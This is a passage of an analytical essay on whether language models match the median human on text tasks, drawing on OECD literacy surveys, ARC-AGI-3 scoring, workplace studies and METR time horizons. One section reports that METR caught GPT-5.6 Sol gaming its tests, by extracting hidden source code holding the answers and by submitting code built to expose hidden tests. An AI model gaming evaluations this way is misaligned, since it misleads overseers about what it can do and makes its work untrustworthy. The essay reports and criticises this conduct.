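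For the second stage, Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. They require this much schooling because they want to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire at school. In the shorter announcement on Google's blog, they mention only "adults". The two versions would give different results, because leaving out people with little schooling raises the median on most tasks that involve reading. The median would also differ between a sample of Americans and a sample of the world's population.

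The protocol avoids medians near zero through its choice of tasks. The education requirement doesn't do this, since high school graduates are no better at Finnish than other adults. Nearly all adults can remember a list, plan a sequence of steps and guess what someone else believes to some extent, so the median on these tasks is informative. But this choice of tasks also limits how much the protocol can show about premise 2, which covers specialist text work. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual work for which people will use a system.

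They ask evaluators to report the uncertainty in each percentile. This uncertainty comes from badly designed tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability, and chance, since a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task. For the highest standard, they use the 99th percentile of the sample rather than its best performer, partly because it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum.

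The requirement of equal access to tools is hard to meet with modern AI systems. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people. An evaluator can give everyone a calculator, but can't give human participants the equivalent of a harness that summarizes a long conversation and feeds the summary back to the model.

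The paper illustrates the protocol with three invented systems. One scores above the human median on all ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues say it would probably perform well in many real-world situations. Checking whether any real system has this profile requires tests that didn't exist when they wrote the paper. They found that existing tests left large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

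### ARC-AGI and the "100 percent" human

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show the difference between what humans can do and what the median human does. Their colored-grid puzzles are not ordinary text tasks, but their maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, has published unusually detailed data about the people who tried them. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve every task.

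ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games, called environments. Each has several levels, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve 100 percent of the environments. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of environments that humans can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

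The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco (486 people according to its paper, 458 according to its web page). Ten people attempted each environment, once each. An environment could go into the benchmark if at least two of them independently finished every level, even if the other eight failed. Otherwise, its developer had to revise it. The 100 percent figure is true by design, because the foundation kept only environments that some people had solved.

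ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments. These add up to 342 attempts, and players finished every level in 145 of them (42 percent). In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the players finished. In the hardest by this measure, 12 of 14 players failed. So the median player failed in most of these environments, even though humans can solve all of them in the sense that some players finished each one.

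These results partly reflect effort. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending and another $5 for each environment they solved, so giving up on one cost them only $5. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, though nobody prompted players to stop until 20 minutes in. Some of those who failed might have succeeded with more patience or a bigger bonus. The foundation also excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the games, which probably raised the human results a little.

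OpenAI's 48 percent refers to the benchmark's official score, which rewards players for using few actions. Let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* the number that the system used. The system's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap a little above 100 percent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. A level that it doesn't finish counts as zero. Later levels count for more, so in an environment with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

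A person can easily score far below 100 percent under these rules. Someone who matches *h* on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. Someone who finishes all five levels but uses 44 percent more actions than *h* on each scores 48 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) derives its estimate for the average tester from the foundation's gameplay logs.

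The median in this formula also covers only the players who completed the level, so on the hardest levels *h* comes from the few who got that far. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median because one lucky run could distort the baseline. It says the new baseline reflects "more typical human play", which is true of the players who completed the level.

Next to the human percentages, the table lists three more for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains these scores.

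| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Environments that at least two people solved |
| 42% | Attempts at public environments in which the person finished every level |
| 48% | Average human tester's official score, as estimated by OpenAI |
| 62.7% | Astra's official score with the Standard harness |
| 99.9% | Astra's best official score with the Provider Adapter harness |
| 96% | Levels on which Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than *h* |

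The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between turns. With the Standard harness, Astra retains only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets long. The 96 percent comes from a run at the highest reasoning setting, which had an official score of 98.6 percent. In that run, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

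The difference between harnesses also affects comparisons between models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

Astra's 62.7 percent is higher than the average tester's 48, but the two scores come from different games. OpenAI reports its human estimate alongside scores on the public environments, while Astra was scored on a private set of 55 that the foundation describes as much harder for both people and AI. Harder games would probably lower the average person's score, since more players would get stuck. Astra therefore very likely beats the average tester even with the Standard harness, though the two scores alone don't prove it.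 GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average tester on the public environments, with 13.3 percent using the official harness and 38.3 percent using OpenAI's settings.

For a comparison with the median human, the Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness and closer to the way a person plays. According to OpenAI, the Standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, a handicap no human player had. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The Standard harness also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models, which is a good reason to use it for ranking them.

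Even then, the conditions differed, because the people saw colored pictures while OpenAI says its model received each frame as text. The people also cost much less. The foundation paid them roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per environment. Anyone who counts cost as part of performance could still put the median player ahead. But the benchmark measures the number of actions, and Astra with the Provider Adapter has clearly passed the median player on that. The foundation doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and much of what people have to learn outside them does not.

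## How language models compare with people on text tasks

Premise 2 is that language models match or beat the median human across text tasks. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the median player of ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence for it, because people don't ordinarily play those games in writing. Most studies of text work compare models with professionals. The closest thing to a suitable test for ordinary adults is a large international survey of reading ability.

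### How well the median adult reads

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills (also known as PIAAC) about once a decade. In the 2023 round, 31 countries and economies tested people aged 16 to 65. The literacy questions test reading but not writing. They ask people to find, understand and evaluate information in brochures, websites and articles, so they fit the narrow definition of a text task very well.

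The same 500-point scale measures both people's skill and the difficulty of questions. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, someone who scores 300 has a 67 percent chance of correctly answering a question rated 300, a 95 percent chance with one rated 250 and a 28 percent chance with one rated 350. The table gives a sample question for each level, with its difficulty in brackets. The shares cover adults aged 25 to 64 and come from the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*.

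| Level | Score | Sample question | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | Under 226 | Find the number of docking bases in a short brochure about bicycle rental (215) | 27% |
| 2 | 226 to 275 | Use a six-page website to find out how to order a recycling cart (270) | 31% |
| 3 | 276 to 325 | Decide which advertised benefits of online courses an employee's story supports (325) | 30% |
| 4 or above | 326 and over | Pick the statement that both a blogger and a researcher in an article would accept (362) | 12% |

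The lowest two rows add up to 58 percent, so the median adult reads at Level 2. The average score, 259, is also in Level 2. Someone with that score would answer the recycling question correctly a little less than two-thirds of the time. The question about the blogger and the researcher is about 100 points above that score. A gap of 50 points cuts the success rate to about 28 percent, so the typical adult would usually get this question wrong.

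This may surprise people whose friends and colleagues mostly went to university, because adults with a degree or similar qualification average 283 points, which is Level 3. Those who didn't finish upper secondary school average 207, and Google DeepMind's protocol would exclude them. In that group, 61 percent fall below Level 2, compared with 30 percent of people who finished upper secondary school and went no further.

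The median also varies widely by country. In Finland, Japan, Norway and Sweden, more than 60 percent of adults reach at least Level 3, so the median adult there does too. In Chile, 53 percent are at Level 1 or below, according to the OECD's *Adult literacy skills*. A system that read exactly as well as the median OECD adult would be below the median in Finland and above it in Chile.

Some of the lowest scores reflect language more than ability. In 2023, the survey began to include people who couldn't speak the local language well enough to answer its background questions, and the OECD estimated their scores from facts such as their age and education. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that they made up 1.7 percent of respondents. Nine in ten were born abroad, and 31 percent had at least a post-secondary qualification. This group is too small to move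 the median much, but it raises the question of whether a fair comparison would test people in their best language. Most comparisons with models already do, though this is usually unstated.

### How AI does on the reading test

The OECD has also used its survey to assess AI. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that AI could outperform 90 percent of adults in literacy. This figure is based on expert opinion rather than a language model's score on the test, so it supports premise 2 for reading less strongly than such a score would.

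In 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer experts whether AI could answer each of the 57 literacy questions, and took the majority view on each one. Since the OECD classes only 22 of these questions as Level 2 or easier, most of the test is hard for the median adult. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* compares the experts' estimate with the success rates of adults:

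| Group | Literacy questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Adults at Level 2 | 41% |
| Average adult | 50% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% |
| AI, as estimated by experts | 80 to 83% |
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% |

The 90 percent figure comes from the same comparison. The experts thought AI would do at least as well as Level 3 adults on easy, medium and hard questions. In the earlier survey round that the OECD used for this calculation, 54 percent of adults scored below Level 3 and 35 percent scored at Level 3, about 90 percent together.

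The experts were often thinking of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and they made their estimates about a year before ChatGPT came out. About a fifth of their answers were "maybe" or "don't know", and the OECD left those out of its basic estimate. But the trend was steep. A similar panel in 2016 had put AI's score at 55 percent, and the 2021 panel expected AI to solve every question by 2026.

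On numeracy, five experts thought that AI could answer most of the questions, and five thought that it could answer few of them. Their discussion showed that some had imagined a set of narrow programs, each built for one type of question, while others had imagined a single system that could handle all the questions and similar ones outside the test. They largely agreed that the narrow programs were feasible and the general system wasn't. Only the general system would have counted toward AGI, so a majority vote that mixed the two was of little use for judging progress toward it.

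A current model would almost certainly beat the median adult on the literacy test. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions on the bar exam, which require much closer reading than a recycling website. An evaluator could check this directly, because the OECD keeps many of the survey's questions private, which reduces the risk of contamination. But the test couldn't show how far above people a model is, because it has no Level 5 questions. The OECD left them out partly because they would have taken respondents too long.

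Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. The OECD warns that a good result on its survey doesn't mean AI can handle everyday reading as flexibly as an adult with the same result. Someone who can find the recycling instructions on one website can find them on another. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers test applicants for specialist skills and assume they have the basic abilities of human adults, which isn't a safe assumption for AI systems.

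The OECD's newer assessment, *Overview of current AI capabilities*, covers much more than reading tests and rates language models less favourably. It puts them at Level 3 for language, but on a different scale, where Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. The experts placed the models only just inside Level 3 because these reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went. The scale compares AI with the whole of human ability rather than with a percentile, so a model could be rated Level 3 and still beat the median adult. The rating covers models available in November 2024, such as GPT-4o, which are now badly out of date.

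Comparing model scores with literacy statistics can also mislead. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) notes that models scored above 94 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, while only 12 percent of American adults have proficient literacy. The ARC score is the share of questions answered correctly, whereas the literacy figure is a share of people, so it doesn't show whether American adults would average 50 percent or 90 percent on the science test.

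### Workers judge the models

Reading is a small part of most jobs. Across the 39 countries and economies in the survey's earlier round, the OECD found that 52 percent of workers read memos or emails every day, but only 8 percent read professional journals and 8 percent read books. The texts are mostly easy, which favors the models. But fewer than 1 percent of workers use literacy or numeracy every day without also using at least one of eight other skills, such as problem solving, organizing or influencing people. More than a third combine reading with five or more of those skills. Researchers therefore have to test models on actual work to find out whether they can do text tasks in the wide sense.

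*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of this type, draws its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation. The researchers collected more than 17,000 evaluations covering over 3,000 tasks. They used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model might help a worker finish in at least 10 percent less time. They then wrote two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five models from a pool of more than 40.

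People with experience in the job checked that each example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9 as a hypothetical manager would. A 6 means that the answer needs minor edits. The top three ratings are for work that the manager could use as it is:

- 7: minimally sufficient;
- 8: of average quality;
- 9: of superior quality.

Mertens and colleagues mainly count an answer as a success if it scores at least 7. They estimate that, by this standard, models succeeded on about 50 percent of three- to four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when success rates were rising by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. If that trend has continued, the figure is now around 75 percent.

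The most surprising result is how little the length of the task matters. Let *p* be the probability of success and *T* the number of minutes that a person would need. For the minimally sufficient standard, pooling all the models, the fitted curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(*T*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and the probability of success is 63 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for the curves for all three standards.

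| Time a person needs | Minimally sufficient or better | Average quality or better | Superior quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69% | 58% | 31% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 10 hours | 56% | 45% | 23% |

The models' success rate is only 13 percentage points lower on ten-hour tasks than on ten-minute ones. METR found a much steeper decline on research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the steepness may depend on how many steps of a task rely on earlier ones. An early mistake in a program can break everything that follows, while a weak paragraph in a long report leaves the others intact. Evaluators may also find it harder to spot errors in long documents than in short ones, which would make the measured decline smaller than the real one.

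The middle column is the study's closest test of premise 2. If "average quality" means the middle of what workers in the job produce, about half of human work should reach it by definition. The models reached it about half the time on one-hour tasks. On this interpretation, they already matched the typical worker on those tasks, even though the pool included old and very small models as well as GPT-5.

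That interpretation relies heavily on one word in a rating scale. The evaluators didn't rate human answers to the same tasks, so nobody knows how often a worker's first draft would have earned an 8. It might be less than half the time, because managers often ask for changes to competent work, or more than half if evaluators think of average work as something most of their colleagues manage. Having the evaluators also rate a few hundred human answers, without telling them which ones they were, would have settled this.

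The selection of tasks also helped the models. GPT-4 had screened out tasks on which language models seemed unlikely to be useful, so the 65 percent success rate applies only to promising tasks, not to all the writing that workers do. Tasks also had to fit in a prompt, which excludes work like the email about the late delivery unless someone writes down the background first.

Success varied by type of job, from 47 percent on legal tasks to 73 percent on those in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out purely physical work, so the second figure covers only the text side of repair jobs, which is probably simpler than legal writing.

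Mertens and colleagues project that by 2029 models will do most text-related tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80 to 95 percent of the time. They treat this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace. They expect near-perfect success to take several years longer, because models' success rates change little with task length, which helps them on long tasks but means they still fail many short ones.

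### Comparing finished work

Unlike the O*NET study, OpenAI's GDPval includes human answers. People in the relevant profession compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. According to Briefly's *OpenAI tested GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini on real-world tasks*, GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine of the largest sectors of the American economy. The occupations include lawyers, software engineers, pharmacists, detectives and social workers. Mertens and colleagues point out that their own study covers about ten times as many occupations.

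A model that wins half of its blind comparisons with professionals' work is about level with those professionals. This is a better standard than a manager's imagined reaction, but the professionals aren't the median human. A low score on GDPval can refute the more interesting claim that models match the people who do these jobs, but it can't refute premise 2 if "human" means all adults, because most adults couldn't do these tasks at all.

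The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects instead of single pieces of work. Whole projects are much harder to do well, even if a model does each part as well as it would on its own. Suppose a project has ten parts, the model gets each part right 90 percent of the time, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, the client will accept 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the projects, while grading each part separately would give a score of 90 percent.

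Studies can therefore produce very different results for the same model without any of them being wrong. The O*NET study measures whether an answer is good enough to use, GDPval whether it is as good as a professional's, and the Remote Labor Index whether the entire job is done. People who believe AGI is here tend to cite the first type of result, and skeptics the last. Evaluating premise 2 also requires knowing how often people would succeed under the same rule, which none of the three studies reports.

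*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are presumably much better at persuasion than the median adult, so a system that beats them should beat the median adult too. The result is also hard to dismiss as test-taking, because people gave away their own money. But the study covers only one skill, and a model that could persuade a landlord to return a deposit might still miss a court filing deadline.

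### Office work that models still fail

The strongest models still fail at a lot of office work. AGI Society lists the scores OpenAI reported for Astra, including 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Both benchmarks test AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software.

These results are fair evidence against the claim that models do nearly all computer work well, but they don't yet refute premise 2, because AGI Society reports them without a human score. Astra would be far below the median office worker if that worker scored 90 percent on AutomationBench with the same tools and time limit, and far above if that worker scored 20 percent.

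Prunty and colleagues compare interpreting a benchmark score to judging a high-jumper who clears 85 percent of attempts without knowing the height of the bar. Astra scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The median adult would get nearly all of them wrong, so Astra is much better than the median human on that test even though it misses more than two-fifths of the questions. A similar score on ordinary office chores could mean that Astra is worse than the median human at them.

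It's reasonable to guess that people do better than Astra on at least some AutomationBench tasks, because companies wouldn't pay employees who failed at office work most of the time. But employees can usually ask colleagues, learn the company's systems over months and correct mistakes when someone complains. A person new to the company, given the same tasks with a time limit and nobody to ask, might do quite badly. That person is also a better comparison for the model, which hasn't had months to learn the job either.

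Other evidence suggests that office work is among the jobs closest to what AI can do. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the requirements of occupations with the abilities of AI in nine areas, from language to robotics. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need judgment in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for decisions. Even where the gap is small, AI still falls short of the job's requirements. The next closest groups after office and administrative support include production work and food preparation, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, although chatbots cannot prepare food. A job can rank as close to AI's abilities because its requirements are modest.

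### What the evidence supports

If a text task means work on a supplied passage, as in the narrow reading, premise 2 is very probably true on average for the median adult, who reads at Level 2 on the OECD's scale and has trouble combining information from two articles. In 2021, experts already expected AI to do much better than that, and models have improved enormously since. But the evidence is indirect, since it comes from expert estimates and tests taken by other groups.

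The stricter claim that models match the median person on every narrow text task is unproven. Models may do worse than the median person at copying the characters between two positions in a document, depending on which tools the models and the people can use.

On the wide reading, which covers anything a person could do by writing, the answer depends on the comparison group. Models easily outperform the general adult population on specialist tasks, but that is little evidence of how good they are. The O*NET study compares them with people who do the work, and suggests that models from 2024 and 2025 produced average work about half the time, on tasks selected to suit them. That result is consistent with models matching the median worker, but doesn't establish that they do.

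The wide reading also includes work that these studies hardly cover, such as the tenant's months of letters to her landlord or an email that depends on what a colleague said last week. Nobody has shown that models match the median adult on such work, and their failures on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam give reason to doubt it. Giving a few hundred tasks from those benchmarks to ordinary office workers would show whether the models do worse than people.

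## Reliability and the length of tasks

A model that completes a task in half its attempts has a 50 percent success rate, which is different from being at the 50th percentile, a rank among people. Premise 2, the comparison with the median human, is a claim about percentiles, but most published figures on long tasks are success rates.

A model can have a high success rate and a low percentile rank among humans, or the reverse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could get most of the questions wrong and still be above the median adult, who would miss nearly all of them. But if the median adult correctly copies a phone number from a letter onto a form 99 times in 100, a model that succeeds 90 times in 100 is usually right but below the median.

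A percentile is ambiguous when a model's work is inconsistent. A model might write an excellent report on half its attempts and a useless one on the rest, while the median worker writes a decent report every time. The model would win half the comparisons, but an employer who needs every report to be usable would choose the worker. Burnell and colleagues note that results vary most between attempts on complex tasks with several steps, so a percentile based on one attempt at such a task is weak evidence.

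### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of performance on long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.
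2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve of success against task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

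The curve is a logistic one. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Solving for *t* gives the longest task that the model completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

On the original set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures imply that β is about 0.58, which can be used to extend the curve to other success rates.

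| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99 percent row is close to meaningless. METR says measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99 percent, so every model's horizon at that level would be zero.

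The choice of success rate also affects how models compare. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50 percent, but only two minutes longer at 80 percent.

These figures show how long tasks take people who finish them, not what share of people finish, so none of them is a percentile. METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. A model that completes half of five-hour tasks is doing better than these professionals if they complete 40 percent,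 but much worse if they complete 90 percent. The median adult, who can't program, would complete almost none.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR has in mind long tasks like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem.

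### The latest figures

In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a 50 percent time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few nearly that long, so the upper end of the curve depended on a handful of results and the choice of formula.

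Even Opus 4.6's figure is uncertain. It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The formula can also give a better model a shorter 50 percent horizon. When METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length.

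Another weakness of the 80 percent horizon is that tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon is within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight improvement could lengthen the horizon a lot.

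*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update includes much longer tasks than the old set, so the 16-hour warning doesn't automatically apply to it.

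It also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, says that models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That is clearly a text task, although the people who do it well are probably not typical adults.

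### What happens when errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one. As in the ten-part freelance project, small error rates compound when a single error ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

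This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Now suppose the model checks each step, catches some share of its errors and redoes those steps once, again with a 99 percent chance of success. If the checks never reject correct work, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors caught | Success on a task of 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
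| All | 99% |

The model makes first-time errors equally often in every row. On long tasks, noticing errors can therefore matter more than making slightly fewer of them. Errors are easier for the model to notice in software tasks, because a crash is a clear sign that something is wrong, while a letter to a landlord that cites the wrong law gives no such sign.

The assumption that errors are independent is the less realistic one. If a model had a constant chance of error per step and never corrected its errors, its 50 percent horizon would be about three times its 80 percent horizon (69 steps compared with 22 at a 1 percent error rate). Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was almost eleven times its 80 percent horizon, so its success fell more slowly with length than it would with a constant error rate. Success fell even more slowly on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

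One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. METR looked at GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits how much retrying can achieve. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, so its overall success rate is 50 percent. If it gets three attempts at each task and someone can recognize a correct result, it will complete 87.5 percent of the mixed tasks but still none of the ones it always fails. Its overall rate rises to about 63 percent, and more attempts could never take it past two-thirds. If it had a 50 percent chance on every task, three attempts would raise its overall rate to 87.5 percent.

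People make mistakes on easy steps too. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. At those rates, someone who did 100 steps without checking their work would get every step right only 37 to 61 percent of the time. People still finish long jobs, largely because they reread their work, test it and ask others to look at it.

Comparing a model's unchecked first attempt with a person's corrected final draft would be unfair. Both should have the same chance to check their work, and failures should count for both. METR excludes failed human attempts, which makes sense for estimating how long a task takes, but a comparison of reliability has to include them unless the cause of failure was unrelated to the task.

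### How a scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

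METR normally marks attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. It also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

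So the same attempts put GPT-5.6 Sol either slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 or more than twenty times ahead of it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for deciding whether a model can do a job, because a client who pays for a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests. We would also fail a human contractor who stole the answers. But the rule can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the instructions had been clearer. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

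### Is a worker more than a series of tasks?

Employers hire people for months of work rather than single answers, so a critic can argue that matching the median worker means being dependable for weeks: remembering what the client wanted, noticing when something has gone wrong and finishing most jobs to an acceptable standard. METR's earlier tasks couldn't test this because they were self-contained and involved no interaction with a person, while most human projects that last months require collaboration.

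Data from inside AI companies partly supports the critic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents succeeded on their own in 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23 and 13 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

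Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80 percent horizons, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, at about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR times professionals who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times.

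As with GDPval, these failures are evidence only against the claim that models match professionals. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI and found that none met the institute's standard for employees, which is also evidence only against that claim.

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that people are inconsistent too. METR estimates that a skilled professional's time on a single attempt can easily be two or three times longer or shorter than the task's typical length. New employees misunderstand instructions, and managers review their work. OpenAI doesn't report how often its own researchers would finish the same tasks on the first try without help, so 46 percent may be closer to human performance than it seems.

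This is a good answer to anyone who demands near-perfect work from a model but not from a person. It is less convincing if it is meant to show that the two need similar supervision. A manager learns which jobs to leave to an employee, but this is harder with a model that may fail a task nearly identical to one it has just completed. Cheating makes supervision harder still, because the result looks like success. METR also warns that halving the number of times a person has to step in may not halve that person's work, since the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

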